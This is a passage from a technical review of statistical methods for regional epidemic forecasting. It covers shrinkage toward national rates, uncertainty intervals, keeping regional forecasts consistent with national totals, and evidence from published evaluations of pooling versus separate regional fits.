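| 18 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 35 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

At 35 infections, the mixture treats the region as an outlier, and the estimate stays largely at the region's own rate. At 18, about what the outbreak in the two-week forecast would produce, the mixture makes almost no difference. One week's data are too weak to show that the region is unusual, and changing the prior's shape adds no evidence.

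Heavy-tailed priors also have risks that crime counts may not reveal. One superspreading event or a batch of late records can produce 35 infections in a week when transmission hardly changed, and a heavy-tailed prior would barely shrink the resulting estimate toward the national average. The forecaster should therefore also allow for overdispersion in the counts. The theorem by Hamura and colleagues covers only very large counts, so it does not protect the estimate for a region where people recover unusually slowly.

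A cruder remedy limits how far shrinkage may move an estimate from the raw rate, for instance to one standard error. If the national β is 0.15, the standard error for 70 case-days is 0.046. With this limit, the region with 18 infections gets a β of 0.211 instead of 0.178, and its forecast rises from 3.0-fold to 4.7-fold growth. The limit also makes estimates noisier elsewhere, because even in a region exactly at the national rate, it would override the estimator about one week in five. COVIDici's rule instead limits how far a region may move from the national value.

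### A national rate that moves

An apparent local departure may be partly a national change that the prior does not reflect. Engebretsen and colleagues estimated Norway's national reproduction number at 0.60 in the first weeks of January 2021 and 1.50 for most of February. Shrinking a county's February estimate toward a winter average would have hidden a nationwide rise.

The forecaster can recalculate θ0 each week, or estimate the national curve and the regional ones together. *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes with application to epidemics* takes the second approach. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, usually one in which values at nearby dates are similar. The model writes the transmission curve of region i as

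x_i(t) = μ(t) + D_i(t)

where μ(t) is a curve shared by all regions and D_i(t) is the region's own deviation. If the shared curve has variance σμ² and the deviations have variance σx², the correlation between two regions on the same date is

ρ = σμ² / (σμ² + σx²)

The model estimates both variances from the data. It shrinks the regional estimates strongly toward the shared curve when ρ is near 1, and in effect estimates each region separately when ρ is near 0.

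The paper tested this on simulated sets of ten curves. When the true ρ was 0.67, sharing reduced the mean absolute error of forecasts from 0.983 to 0.956, about 3 per cent. When the curves were unrelated, sharing made forecasts only slightly less accurate. ρ was hard to estimate precisely. For a true value of 0.67, 95 per cent of the estimates fell between 0.31 and 0.82, even with ten curves of 100 time points each.

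The paper then forecast reproduction numbers one week ahead for 11 European countries in early 2022. The best version gave each country its own ρ and had a mean absolute error of 0.0067 on the log scale, compared with 0.0072 without pooling. Estimated ρ was high for Poland (0.68) and Estonia (0.60) but close to zero for Finland (0.01) and the United Kingdom (0.02). Forecasters want this pattern, with strong pooling for typical countries and almost none for unusual ones. However, the test covered only six weeks, and its data were reproduction numbers estimated by another model. The small errors therefore measure how well the method extends that model's curves, which is easier than predicting cases.

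In two other applications, the paper fitted an epidemic model to case or death counts. For chikungunya outbreaks, it estimated ρ at 0.51 (interval 0.09 to 0.84) in French Polynesia and 0.08 in the French West Indies. Letting transmission on each island vary over time fitted the data much better than a constant island effect, but sharing the curves between islands made little further difference.

For COVID-19 deaths in four English age groups, ρ was 0.92, and sharing information between the curves improved predictions substantially when the curves followed Brownian motion, which changes in independent random steps, but not when they were smoother. These fits took 18 to 38 hours of computing time, compared with a few minutes for the European countries. The method would therefore suit weekly regional forecasts best if the forecaster first estimated each region's reproduction number and then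 shared information between the curves.

### The cost of each kind of error

How much pooling is right also depends on what a health authority does with the estimate. Too much pooling delays the response to a local outbreak, and too little sends investigators to places where nothing has happened. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, turn the costs of the two errors into a rule. The authority should act when the probability that action is needed, given the data, reaches

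threshold = (false alarm − correct waiting) / (false alarm + missed action − correct action − correct waiting)

Each term is the loss from the corresponding outcome. If correct decisions carry no loss and a missed outbreak is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 1/2.

Suppose an authority wants to know which regions have a β above 0.20, and its threshold is 1/10. The table gives results for an invented region with 70 case-days, first with a flat prior, which treats every β as equally plausible, and then with the national prior (mean 0.15, M = 200).

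| | Flat prior | National prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest weekly infections that raise an alarm | 9 | 16 |
| Chance of a false alarm if β is 0.15 | 72% | 7% |
| Chance of an alarm if β is 0.25 | 99% | 67% |

In a country with 100 such regions, all at the national rate, the flat prior would produce 72 false alarms a week and the national prior seven. However, the national prior would miss a third of real outbreaks in their first week. For regions with equal case-days, both rules set a minimum number of infections for an alarm, and the authority could have picked any minimum by hand. The national prior's advantage is that it sets a sensible minimum for regions of every size from one set of costs.

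After months of seven false alarms a week, an authority may start to ignore alarms. The harm from a false alarm then includes the outbreaks that officials later overlook, which raises the threshold. Superspreading adds to the false alarms, because it produces more high counts by chance than these Poisson calculations allow for.

Some delay in detecting a resurgence is unavoidable, however the forecaster pools regional data. In *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, Parag and Donnelly (2022) found that even with perfect reporting, nobody can reliably detect a resurgence without a delay of roughly one generation time, the interval between one infection and the next. They estimated that declines can be detected five to ten times faster, since they usually begin when cases are plentiful.

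Imperfect reporting widens that difference. Parag, Lambert and colleagues considered an authority that acts when reported cases pass a fixed level, but records only a fraction of infections, after a fixed delay. The missing cases add to the delay when an epidemic is growing and partly offset it when the epidemic is shrinking. For example, suppose the authority records half of infections, five days late. If infections grow by 15 per cent a day, reported cases reach the level about 9.6 days after infections do. If infections shrink at that rate, reported cases fall below the level less than half a day after infections do. In 1,000 simulated COVID-19 epidemics, the average lag was more than six times longer for growth than for decline.

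Strong pooling toward a steady national rate makes the slower of these two responses even slower. A forecaster could justify a smaller M for β when infections are rising, or when a missed outbreak would be especially harmful, as in a region with few hospital beds. The forecaster should choose M before seeing the week's counts, because lowering it only for regions that look alarming would bring back the noise that pooling reduces.

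Monitoring only the national reproduction number, R, can delay the detection of a local resurgence because it in effect weights each group by its circulating infections, as Parag and Obolski (2023) point out in *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection*. In *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* (2026), Parag, Santillana and colleagues add that a national R of 1 can conceal groups with growing epidemics, while the highest group R exaggerates noise. They recommend a compromise, E, which is a weighted average of the groups' R values in which each value is its own weight. For two groups with equal circulating infections and R values of 0.6 and 1.4, the national R is 1.0, the highest group R is 1.4 and E is 1.16.

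E is always at least as high as the plain mean of the groups' R values, and noise raises it further. If 100 regions all had a true R of 1 and an expected 10.5 infections each, their raw estimates would give an E of about 1.10, and the highest estimate would be about 1.8. Calculating E from shrunk estimates would reduce this false signal, but it would also weaken a real signal from a small region.

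An authority can forecast with the shrunk rate and separately check how surprising each region's count is. In a region at the national β of 0.15, 18 or more infections in 70 case-days happen by chance in about 2 per cent of weeks. A phone call to the local laboratory takes little effort, so it would be worth making after a count of 18, even if the forecast stays close to the national rate.

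## Uncertainty after shrinkage

A region's shrunk rate is the mean of its posterior, which is a gamma distribution. For Region A, the posterior has shape 22 and rate 270, so its mean is 0.081, its standard deviation is √22/270, or 0.017, and its central 95 per cent interval is 0.051 to 0.119. Region A's two removals alone would give an interval of 0.003 to 0.103. Region B has the same shrunk rate, but its interval is only 0.074 to 0.087 because it has 100 times as many case-days.

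### Uncertain rates and uncertain counts

Next week's removals are less certain than the rate, because the count would vary by chance even if the forecaster knew the rate exactly. Suppose the coming week has E′ case-days. Averaging the Poisson distribution over the posterior gives a negative binomial distribution for the count, with

mean = E′ × shrunk rate

variance = mean × (1 + E′/(E + M))

The 1 in the brackets represents chance, and the fraction represents uncertainty about the rate. The table shows the results of the formulas for both invented regions, assuming each has as many case-days next week as this week.

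| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected removals | 5.7 | 564 |
| Variance from chance | 5.7 | 564 |
| Variance from the uncertain rate | 1.5 | 548 |
| Total variance | 7.2 | 1,112 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 33 |

Knowing the removal rate exactly would remove only a fifth of the variance in Region A's one-week forecast, but half in Region B's. The rate matters more over longer periods, because random variation partly averages out while an error in the rate compounds. An error of one standard deviation in Region A's removal rate makes its two-week forecast of active cases too high or too low by a factor of about 1.3.

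Multiplying Region A's rate interval by 70 case-days gives 3.6 to 8.3 expected removals. If a health authority published this as the range for next week's count, the count would fall within it only 64% of the time. The 95% interval for the count is 1 to 12, which is wider because it also includes random variation in the number of removals. COVIDici's intervals were too narrow because they left out this variation.

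In a full epidemic model, the forecaster draws each rate from its posterior, runs the model with random daily infections and removals, and repeats this thousands of times. The simulations also account for uncertainty about next week's case-days. Overdispersion widens the forecast intervals further.

### Estimating the prior adds uncertainty

These calculations treat θ0 and M as known, but the forecaster has usually estimated both from the regions' data. An error in θ0 shifts every region's estimate, and an error in M shrinks each estimate too much or too little. Intervals that leave out these errors are too narrow, especially when there are few regions and their local weights are low.

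Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, proposed adding a term for each error. For k regions with the same sampling variance σ², shrunk toward their average, the variance of an estimate becomes

w × σ² + (1 − w) × σ²/k + [2(1 − w)²/(k − 3)] × (raw rate − average)²

The first term is the usual variance, the second allows for error in the average, and the third allows for error in the amount of shrinkage. The third term grows with a region's distance from the average, because the same error in the amount of shrinkage shifts the estimate more when the region is further away.

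Suppose Region A belongs to a group of invented regions with 70 case-days each, whose raw rates average 0.10 and vary as much as an M of 200 implies. Under the normal approximation that Morris uses, the standard deviation of Region A's estimate would be 0.019 if the prior were known. It is 0.021 if the prior is estimated from 100 regions and 0.034 if it is estimated from ten, not much better than the 0.038 of a raw rate.

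Morris's 95% intervals for the 18 baseball players contained all 18 season averages and were 37% shorter than the conventional ones, which contained 17. There is no formal proof that the coverage always reaches 95%, although Morris's calculations suggested that any shortfall is negligible. When regions barely differ, the intervals are too wide. Regions of unequal size need a more complicated version, which Morris supported mainly with simulations.

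A fully Bayesian model makes the same allowance automatically. Suppose the data from all the regions leave two values of M equally plausible, 40 and 1,000. Region A's estimate would be 0.055 (standard deviation 0.022) if M is 40 and 0.095 (standard deviation 0.009) if M is 1,000. The average estimate is 0.075, with a standard deviation of 0.027, which is larger than either because it also includes the difference between the two estimates.

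### When the prior has the wrong shape

Both corrections still assume that the true rates follow a particular distribution, such as a gamma or a normal. This assumption matters little for the estimates themselves. Morris shows that, for Poisson counts with a gamma prior, the expected squared error is the same whatever the shape of the true distribution, provided the prior has the right mean and variance. This result does not extend to intervals.

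Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, calculated that the coverage of nominal 95% intervals based on a normal prior can be as low as 74%. This worst case occurs when shrinkage is very strong, about a quarter of regions lie roughly two between-region standard deviations from the average, and the rest lie exactly on it. Every interval is then centred near the average and is just too short to reach the outlying regions.

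The risk of low coverage falls as the local weight, w, rises. If w is at least 0.3, coverage cannot fall below 90 per cent. With M at 200, a region needs 86 case-days to reach that weight, and Region A has 70.

The robust interval keeps the usual shrunk estimate but does not assume that the true values are normally distributed. It relies instead on their variance and kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are), both estimated from the data, and is wide enough to give at least 95 per cent coverage for any distribution with that variance and kurtosis. When the true values are normal and w is at least 0.1, it is at most 11 per cent longer than the conventional interval.

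In simulations with 100 to 500 units and 24 combinations of distribution and noise level, the lowest average coverage was between 79 and 85 per cent for the conventional intervals and between 92 and 94 per cent for the robust ones. With skewed measurement errors and only ten observations per unit, the robust intervals' coverage fell to 88 per cent. Small removal counts are also skewed, so coverage may be similarly low in very small regions.

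The robust method guarantees 95 per cent coverage on average over the regions, so coverage in some regions can be much lower. These are roughly the same regions whose estimates shrinkage makes worse, and again the forecaster can't identify them. Intervals that guarantee 95 per cent coverage for every region separately would avoid this problem, but they cannot be much shorter than those around the raw rates. The method also assumes that the spread of true rates is unrelated to how precisely each region is measured. Armstrong and colleagues give a version that drops this assumption by estimating the spread separately for similar units.

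### Shrinking fitted epidemic models

*Frequentist Inference for Semi-mechanistic Epidemic Models with Interventions* (Bong, Ventura and Wasserman, 2023) extends the robust intervals to fitted epidemic models, whose parameters the forecaster has to shrink together. Its renewal model calculates infections from earlier ones, as *epidemia* does. Unlike a compartmental model, it has no susceptible or removed groups and no removal rate.

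The reproduction number R depends on an intervention, such as a lockdown, or on a measure of behaviour, such as mobility. Each region has three main parameters: the initial number of infections, the baseline level of transmission and the effect of the intervention. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the model to each region separately by maximum likelihood, with standard errors that allow for errors correlated from day to day.
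2. Estimate the average of the regional parameters and the matrix Φ, which holds their variances and covariances between regions.
3. Shrink each region's fitted parameters toward the average, using a matrix of weights.
4. Widen each region's interval to allow for the bias that shrinkage adds.

The matrix of weights for a region is

W = Φ(Φ + V)⁻¹

where V holds the sampling variances and covariances of the region's own estimates. With a single parameter, W is the local weight τ²/(τ² + σ²). With several, a change in one parameter brings a matching change in the others.

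Bong and colleagues simulated 100 regions in each of three scenarios and compared their intervals with those of a hierarchical Bayesian model. The Bayesian model had the same priors throughout and assumed that the parameters vary independently of one another across regions. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| How parameters vary between regions | Separate fits, then shrinkage | Hierarchical Bayesian model |
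|---|---|---|
| Independently | 92% | 91% |
| Baseline and intervention effect strongly correlated | 98% | 62% |
| Two clusters of regions | 95% | 34% |

Each figure comes from a single simulated set of 100 regions, so chance alone could move the observed coverage about four points from a true value of 95 per cent. That accounts for the differences within the middle column but not for the figures of 62 and 34 per cent.

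Priors can reduce coverage even without pooling. In a separate test, the team simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five sets of parameter values and fitted them one at a time. Maximum likelihood intervals covered the true intervention effect 93 to 96 per cent of the time. Coverage of the Bayesian intervals fell to 84 per cent for the set of values furthest from the prior means.

Better priors might narrow the gap, as the team acknowledged, but they argued that such priors are hard to choose in advance. They did not test a hierarchical model that lets the parameters be correlated, which *epidemia* allows and which would be a fairer comparison in the second scenario.

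They then applied both methods to daily COVID-19 deaths in 30 US states from February to August 2020. The intervention was the share of mobile phones that spent more than six hours a day away from home. Shrunk maximum likelihood estimates of its effect spread widely around 100. The Bayesian estimates, with priors taken from a study of European lockdowns, clustered around 50 and had very narrow intervals. The methods also gave strikingly different forecasts of New York's deaths under two hypothetical mobility paths.

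With looser priors, most of the Bayesian estimates moved to about 100. This only weakly supports the maximum likelihood results, because the team had first tried even looser priors, got estimates around 600, and then adjusted the priors to bring the two methods closer. Nobody knows the true effect, so the data cannot show which method was right. The model also misplaced the start of the epidemic in several states, which makes its standard errors doubtful.

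The guarantee again concerns average coverage over regions, and it holds only as the number of regions and the length of their records grow. Thirty states is a small sample for estimating a covariance matrix, let alone the fourth moments needed for the widening. The New York forecasts also had bands only for expected deaths, and the team found that bands for the actual counts tended to be very wide.

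### Adding up to the national total

Regional forecasts that use shrunk rates may not add up to the national forecast. Shrinkage itself changes the total slightly. In the invented country with one city and seven smaller regions, the shrunk rates imply 21,026 removals in the week, compared with the 21,000 that occurred, because shrinkage adds more removals in the seven slower regions than it subtracts in the city.

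Exponential growth causes a much larger discrepancy. Suppose two regions have 1,000 active cases each, growing by 5 per cent a day in one and shrinking by 5 per cent a day in the other. A national model with zero net growth forecasts 2,000 active cases after two weeks, but the regional forecasts add up to about 2,510. If shrinkage halves both regional growth rates, the forecasts add up to 2,124. If the regional rates really are that different, the total of 2,510 is correct.

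Noise in the regional rates also inflates the forecast national total, because overestimating a region's growth rate adds more cases than underestimating it by the same amount removes. Suppose a country consists of many regions, each with 70 case-days, a true β of 0.15 and a known γ of 0.10. Forecasts from the raw rates would overstate the national total after a fortnight by 25 per cent on average, and forecasts from the shrunk rates would overstate it by 1.4 per cent.

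Forecasts from separate models can also disagree. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting* (2026) reports that the sum of hospital forecasts of emergency visits differed from the national forecast by 3.9 per cent with a standard time-series method and 20.8 per cent with a standard neural network.

The simplest remedy is to drop the national forecast and add up the regional ones. The flu model in *Multiscale influenza forecasting* does this within each simulation by taking population-weighted averages of the states, so every simulated national figure is consistent with the state figures. However, a national model may be more accurate. *COVID-19 forecasts using Internet search information in the United States* found that its national forecast of deaths was better than the sum of its 51 state-level forecasts, so it constrained their sum to stay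 close to the national forecast.

If regional forecasts don't add up to a trusted national figure, the forecaster must decide how to divide the difference among the regions. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, use the example of two shops with expected sales of 40 and 60, which must be adjusted to total 85. Splitting the difference equally gives 32.5 and 52.5. Dividing it in proportion to the variances, 400 and 100, gives 28 and 57, because the less certain forecast absorbs more of the change. If the forecasts are used to set each shop's stock, and running out is far more costly at the first, the best split is 51 and 34. A health authority allocating hospital beds faces a similar choice.

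Projection adjusts the regional and national forecasts together by the smallest amount that makes them agree. Gibson, Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Improving probabilistic infectious disease forecasting through coherence*, applied it to US flu forecasts, for which the national figure is a population-weighted average of ten regions. A version that weighted regions by population improved forecasts for 79 per cent of the 83 combinations of model and season. The average gain was only 0.002 in the probability assigned to the correct outcome, and the national forecasts got slightly worse. Under a second scoring rule, it improved forecasts for only 53 per cent of the combinations.

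The upper limits of regional intervals do not generally sum to the national upper limit, even when the regional forecasts sum to the national forecast. One hundred regions like Region A would each have an upper limit of 12 removals, or 1,200 in total. If their errors were independent, the upper limit for the national count would be only about 623, because the regions would rarely all have high counts in the same week. In Australian tourism data, Hu and Kang found that the sum of the regional 95th percentiles typically differed from the 95th percentile of the national total by 1.6 times the width of the national 90% interval.

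Treating shrunk rates as independent understates the uncertainty in their combined forecast, though, because every region's estimate depends on the same θ0. If θ0 were 0.005 too high, the total forecast for the 100 regions would be 26 removals too high, which is about one standard deviation of the total error under independence. The forecaster should therefore draw θ0 and M once per simulation, use them for all the regions, and sum the regional counts within that simulation.

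### Maps of shrunk rates

A map of shrunk rates understates how much the true rates vary between regions. For regions of equal size, the variance of the shrunk rates is w times that of the true rates. Among regions with 70 case-days and an M of 200, the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.022, the raw rates 0.044 and the shrunk rates 0.011. Each shrunk rate is the best single guess for its region, but the true rates are scattered around those guesses, which adds to their variation.

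Counting unusual regions by their shrunk rates can give a badly wrong answer. Under the same prior, about 8 per cent of regions have a true removal rate below 0.07. A region with 70 case-days can never have a shrunk rate that low, because even with no removals its estimate is 20/270, or 0.074. To estimate the count, the forecaster should instead add up each region's posterior probability of a rate below 0.07, which is 27 per cent for Region A.

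Differences in region size cause a further distortion, because small regions shrink more and so seldom appear at the extremes. Gelman and Price simulated cancer rates for 3,082 US counties from a gamma prior worth 20 pseudo-events, as in the running example, with no relation between a county's rate and its size. They then highlighted the tenth of counties with the highest rates. These counties averaged 16,000 people when ranked by raw rates and 190,000 when ranked by shrunk rates, while the average across all counties was 80,000.

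Sparsely measured areas also look uniform on such a map, and officials may conclude that rates there are close to average when there are just few data. Gelman and Price suggest drawing several maps, each showing one random value per county from its posterior. Each map has a realistic amount of variation, and features that appear on most of them probably reflect real differences. A county with no data would be in the highest tenth on about one map in ten. However, they expected several maps to confuse most audiences and knew of no satisfactory single map for general use.

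## What forecasting evaluations have found

A direct test of pseudo-count shrinkage would run one compartmental model for many regions with raw, shrunk and national rates, then score all the regional forecasts against later counts. The closest evaluations either compare partial pooling with separate fits in other kinds of model, or use compartmental models but compare only separate regional fits with a single national one.

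### Priors from earlier outbreaks

The nearest match is a study of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus. In *Improving early epidemiological assessment of emerging Aedes-transmitted epidemics using historical data*, Riou, Poletto and Boëlle (2018) retrospectively forecast the 2015–2017 epidemics in Guadeloupe, Martinique and Saint-Martin, using the data available at each stage. Their weekly SIR model calculates expected new cases as the reproduction number times the susceptible share of the population times a weighted sum of recent cases.

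They compared three priors for the reproduction number and for the share of infections that an island reports. The vague prior for the reproduction number is EpiEstim's default. The other two priors came from a hierarchical model of the 2013–2015 epidemics of chikungunya, which the same mosquito species had spread through the same islands. The regional prior describes a typical island, and the local prior is specific to each island. The team adjusted both priors for differences between the two diseases, using data from French Polynesia, where both diseases had occurred. The table gives averages for forecasts made before the peak.

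| | Vague prior | Regional prior | Local prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast epidemic size, as a multiple of the actual size | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Upper limit for weekly cases, as a multiple of the actual peak | 15.3 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Forecast duration, as a multiple of the actual duration | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Delay in the forecast date of the peak (months) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The regional prior, which corresponds to a national prior, removed about 70 per cent of the average overestimate of epidemic size. The local prior, which corresponds to pseudo-counts from a region's own past, removed nearly all of it. Neither improved forecasts of timing much, but both made the forecasts more stable. With the vague prior, the forecast for Martinique fell from 105,000 cases to 8,100 within a week. The local prior gave a forecast of 47,200 when the vague prior gave 105,000, and the final count was 37,400.

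The reproduction number needed much less pooling than the reporting share. The regional prior put the reproduction number between 0.5 and 2.5, equivalent to a pooling strength of about 6 units of infectivity. A few weeks of case data outweighed it, and the estimates soon agreed whichever prior was used. The reporting share was much harder to estimate. In Martinique and Saint-Martin, the vague prior left it uncertain between about 20 and 80 per cent for the whole epidemic. The estimated number of people still susceptible depends on this share, so most of the gain in forecasting epidemic size probably came from the prior on reporting. The two-stage US county forecaster also improved by borrowing the effective population.

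Conditions favoured the method because the earlier epidemics had struck the same populations within about two years and the same surveillance system had recorded them. Three islands are too few to estimate how often such a prior would mislead.

### Joint and separate fits

When a new variant of the COVID-19 virus appears, its share of cases grows at a rate that depends on its advantage over the variants already circulating. Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, estimated these advantages from counts of sequenced virus samples in eight countries during 2022. For two dates in each month, they forecast each variant's share up to 30 days ahead, using only the sequences that laboratories had submitted by that date. They fitted a separate model to each country, then a hierarchical model that partially pooled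 the advantages across countries.

The separate fits were least accurate where sequences were scarce. Vietnam typically had 31 sequences from the previous 30 days and Trinidad and Tobago had 44, and the average error at 30 days was about 12 percentage points in both. South Africa had 173 sequences and an error of 7.0 points, slightly more than the 6.3 points in the United States, which collected about two million sequences that year.

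The hierarchical model matched or beat the separate fits in every country and at every horizon. It was about as accurate as the separate fits in the United States and the United Kingdom, but much more accurate in Vietnam and in Trinidad and Tobago. The local weight w would produce the same pattern. The comparison probably understates the relative gain, because the researchers scored the forecasts against observed shares, which are noisy where sequences are few. Vietnam collected about 115 sequences a week, so chance would typically shift the observed share of a variant at 50 per cent by nearly 5 percentage points.

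A variant's advantage is a difference between growth rates, but it depends largely on the virus, so it should vary less between countries than transmission does. The result is therefore better evidence for strongly pooling biological quantities than for strongly pooling β. When countries were fitted separately, the intervals had the lowest coverage in the countries with the most sequences, which the researchers thought might reflect overdispersion.

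Forecasting hubs provide larger tests. FluSight, organised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collects weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions in each state up to three weeks ahead. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that ranked first in the 2023/24 season. The model relies mainly on gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. After the season, the team refitted that part of the model on less data.

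| Training data | Average weighted interval score | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All locations, three data sources | 30.3 | 94.7% |
| One state at a time, three data sources | 37.8 | 89.1% |
| All locations, hospital admissions only | 41.5 | 83.8% |
| Baseline that carries the latest count forward | 48.5 | 88.8% |

Training on all locations together lowered the score by 20 per cent compared with training on each state alone, and brought coverage close to 95 per cent. Removing the other two data sources worsened the forecasts even more. Those sources cover many past seasons, whereas the admissions series had only one normal season before the test.

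Ray and colleagues did not break the comparison down by population. Their scores are measured in admissions, so large states dominate the average, and a 20 per cent gain is unlikely to have come from small states alone. The evidence also covers only one season.

The joint model learns from all the states how recent trends relate to change over the following weeks, then applies that relationship to each state's latest figures. It does not pull a state's recent growth toward national growth, as pseudo-counts would. The method is closer to that of Ferrari and colleagues, who trained one regression on several similar Italian regions. In another part of the model, the team let the amount of noise differ by state because small states have noisier counts.

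*A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) found a similar benefit for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another winter infection. A neural network trained on seven US states together predicted the midpoint of each season more accurately than networks trained on one state each.

Rankings of whole models are weaker evidence about the effect of pooling, because the competing models also differed in many other ways. The hierarchical influenza model in *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy* (2024) outperformed all but one of 20 FluSight entries from 2023. *Predicting subnational incidence of COVID-19 cases and deaths in EU countries* (Robert, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that shares regression coefficients across the small regions of France, Czechia and Italy. Its national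 case forecasts were about as accurate as the combined forecast of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub and had narrower intervals.

*A computationally efficient framework for realistic epidemic modelling* used simulated data to compare 14-day forecasts of deaths from two versions of an epidemic model, one that links transmission in neighbouring regions and one that treats regions as independent. The linked version scored slightly better even on data simulated from the independent one. Linking regions unnecessarily therefore seems to do little harm to forecasts, as the simulations with exchangeable Gaussian processes also showed.

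### Regional fits against a national one

The main evidence against using one set of rates everywhere comes from Italy. In *Predicting the COVID-19 epidemic*, Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) forecast the country's second wave from 18 October 2020 to 31 January 2021. They fitted a SIRD model to each of 21 regions, added up the regional forecasts, and compared the total with the forecast from one national SIRD model. They calculated raw rates for each week and predicted later rates with a penalised regression, much as Chen and colleagues had.

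The table gives the root mean squared error of the national forecasts.

| | Sum of regions, 1 week | National model, 1 week | Sum of regions, 4 weeks | National model, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active cases | 47,108 | 101,835 | 250,971 | 300,716 |
| Total recoveries | 58,704 | 78,349 | 260,920 | 369,092 |
| Total deaths | 340 | 884 | 3,234 | 5,565 |

The regional approach had lower errors at every horizon. The difference was statistically significant for deaths and recoveries but not for active cases, and the test used only 16 weekly observations. Infections took off at different speeds in different regions, and government restrictions also varied by region, so a single national growth rate described few regions well. The summed regional forecasts followed the autumn rise better but overshot the November peak, by more at longer horizons.

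The Italian study used almost the same components as pseudo-count shrinkage, but it did not test partial pooling and scored only national totals. It also provides little evidence about small regions. With M at 200, shrinkage would hardly have changed the forecast for a region with 10,000 active cases. The result is therefore evidence against fully pooling large regions that really differ, but is compatible with strong shrinkage of small ones.

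In a more recent study, *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, Kim, Pasco and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts of the percentage of emergency department visits due to influenza in 173 health service areas, which are groups of counties that share hospitals. Across three seasons, they compared forecasts made from local data with state forecasts applied to every area in the state, using the same gradient boosting method for both.

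| Horizon | Areas where the local forecast was better | Average reduction in weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 98.8% | 39.2% |
| 2 weeks | 90.8% | 19.6% |
| 3 weeks | 78.6% | 11.4% |
| 4 weeks | 69.4% | 6.5% |

These figures overstate what a forecaster would lose by pooling rates. A state forecast starts from the state's current level of influenza, so it is wrong from the first day in areas with much higher or lower levels. A compartmental forecast with a pooled rate still starts from the district's own active cases. The rapid decline in the advantage suggests that much of it came from the starting level. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that officials might adjust a state forecast to recent local data, which their comparison does not allow for.

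The gains were largest in areas with a small share of their state's population, particularly urban ones. That makes sense, because such areas contribute little to the state average. But the study excluded areas with fewer than 250,000 people, where the data were noisier and pooling should help most. Kim and colleagues cite one earlier hub evaluation in which errors rose as populations fell, and others in which accuracy had no simple relationship with population.

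Forecasts for US states seem to benefit about equally from neighbouring states' data and from the national average. In *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?*, Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2024) forecast weekly influenza-like illness in each state with regressions on that state's past data, using data from 2010 to 2019. Adding data from neighbouring states improved accuracy slightly, and adding the US average instead gave a similar improvement. They concluded that proximity was not the reason for the gain.

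### Regions unlike the average

The most striking forecasting errors come from a hierarchical model that pooled data from countries worldwide. *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* (Kriston, 2020) used case counts up to 29 March 2020 from 251 countries and regions to forecast their totals two weeks, one month and two months later. The model is a logistic curve, in which cumulative cases rise quickly, slow down and level off. Each region has five parameters, including its final number of cases, and the regions' values for each parameter are drawn from a shared normal distribution.

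| | Two weeks | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast more than three times the actual count | 7.2% of regions | 19.1% | 19.5% |
| Forecast less than a third of the actual count | 12.4% of regions | 19.5% | 28.7% |
| Typical error, as a multiplying or dividing factor | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

Forecasts for four in five regions were within a factor of three of the actual count after two weeks, but only about half were after two months. Kriston judged the accuracy surprisingly high, partly because forecast and actual counts correlated strongly on a log scale, but such a correlation is easy to achieve when the starting counts range from 1 to 140,886.

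The largest errors were in regions where the epidemic took an unusual course. After two months, the forecast was 48 times too low for India and about 440 times too low for Bangladesh, where growth had slowed little or not at all. It was about four times too high for Austria, which had contained its first wave very successfully. Kriston attributed such errors to the assumption that control measures were similar everywhere, and suggested pooling only comparable regions.

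The study did not fit a model without pooling, so it does not show how much pooling contributed to the errors. Separate fits might have done worse. Half of the regions had 25 days of data or fewer, and Baek and colleagues showed that the size of an epidemic is almost impossible to estimate that early. The prior therefore had a large influence on the final counts. Kriston also did not divide cases by population, so India had the same prior for its final count as a small island. Pooling daily rates avoids that mistake, and a two-week forecast depends much less on the final size.

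### Sharing some parameters but not others

A study of leprosy in Brazil appears to favour complete pooling over partial pooling. Smith and Gröhn (2015), in *Use of Approximate Bayesian Computation to Assess and Fit Models*, fitted a compartmental model to new cases in the country's five regions up to 2012. For both the milder and the more severe form of the disease, they estimated a transmission rate and a rate of progression from latent infection to disease. Their method simulates the epidemic with many random parameter sets and keeps those whose results are closest to the data.

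| Parameters with one value for all regions | Relative support |
|---|---|
| All four | 8.6 |
| None | 5.2 |
| Transmission rates only | 1.3 |
| Progression rates only | 1.0 |

The two mixed versions probably scored low because the search failed to find their best parameter values. They could use any set of values available to the fully shared version, so their best possible fit was at least as good. But the search had to estimate 12 parameters at once, and the final estimates stayed close to the priors. Transmission and progression rates were also hard to estimate because a change in one could offset a change in the other.

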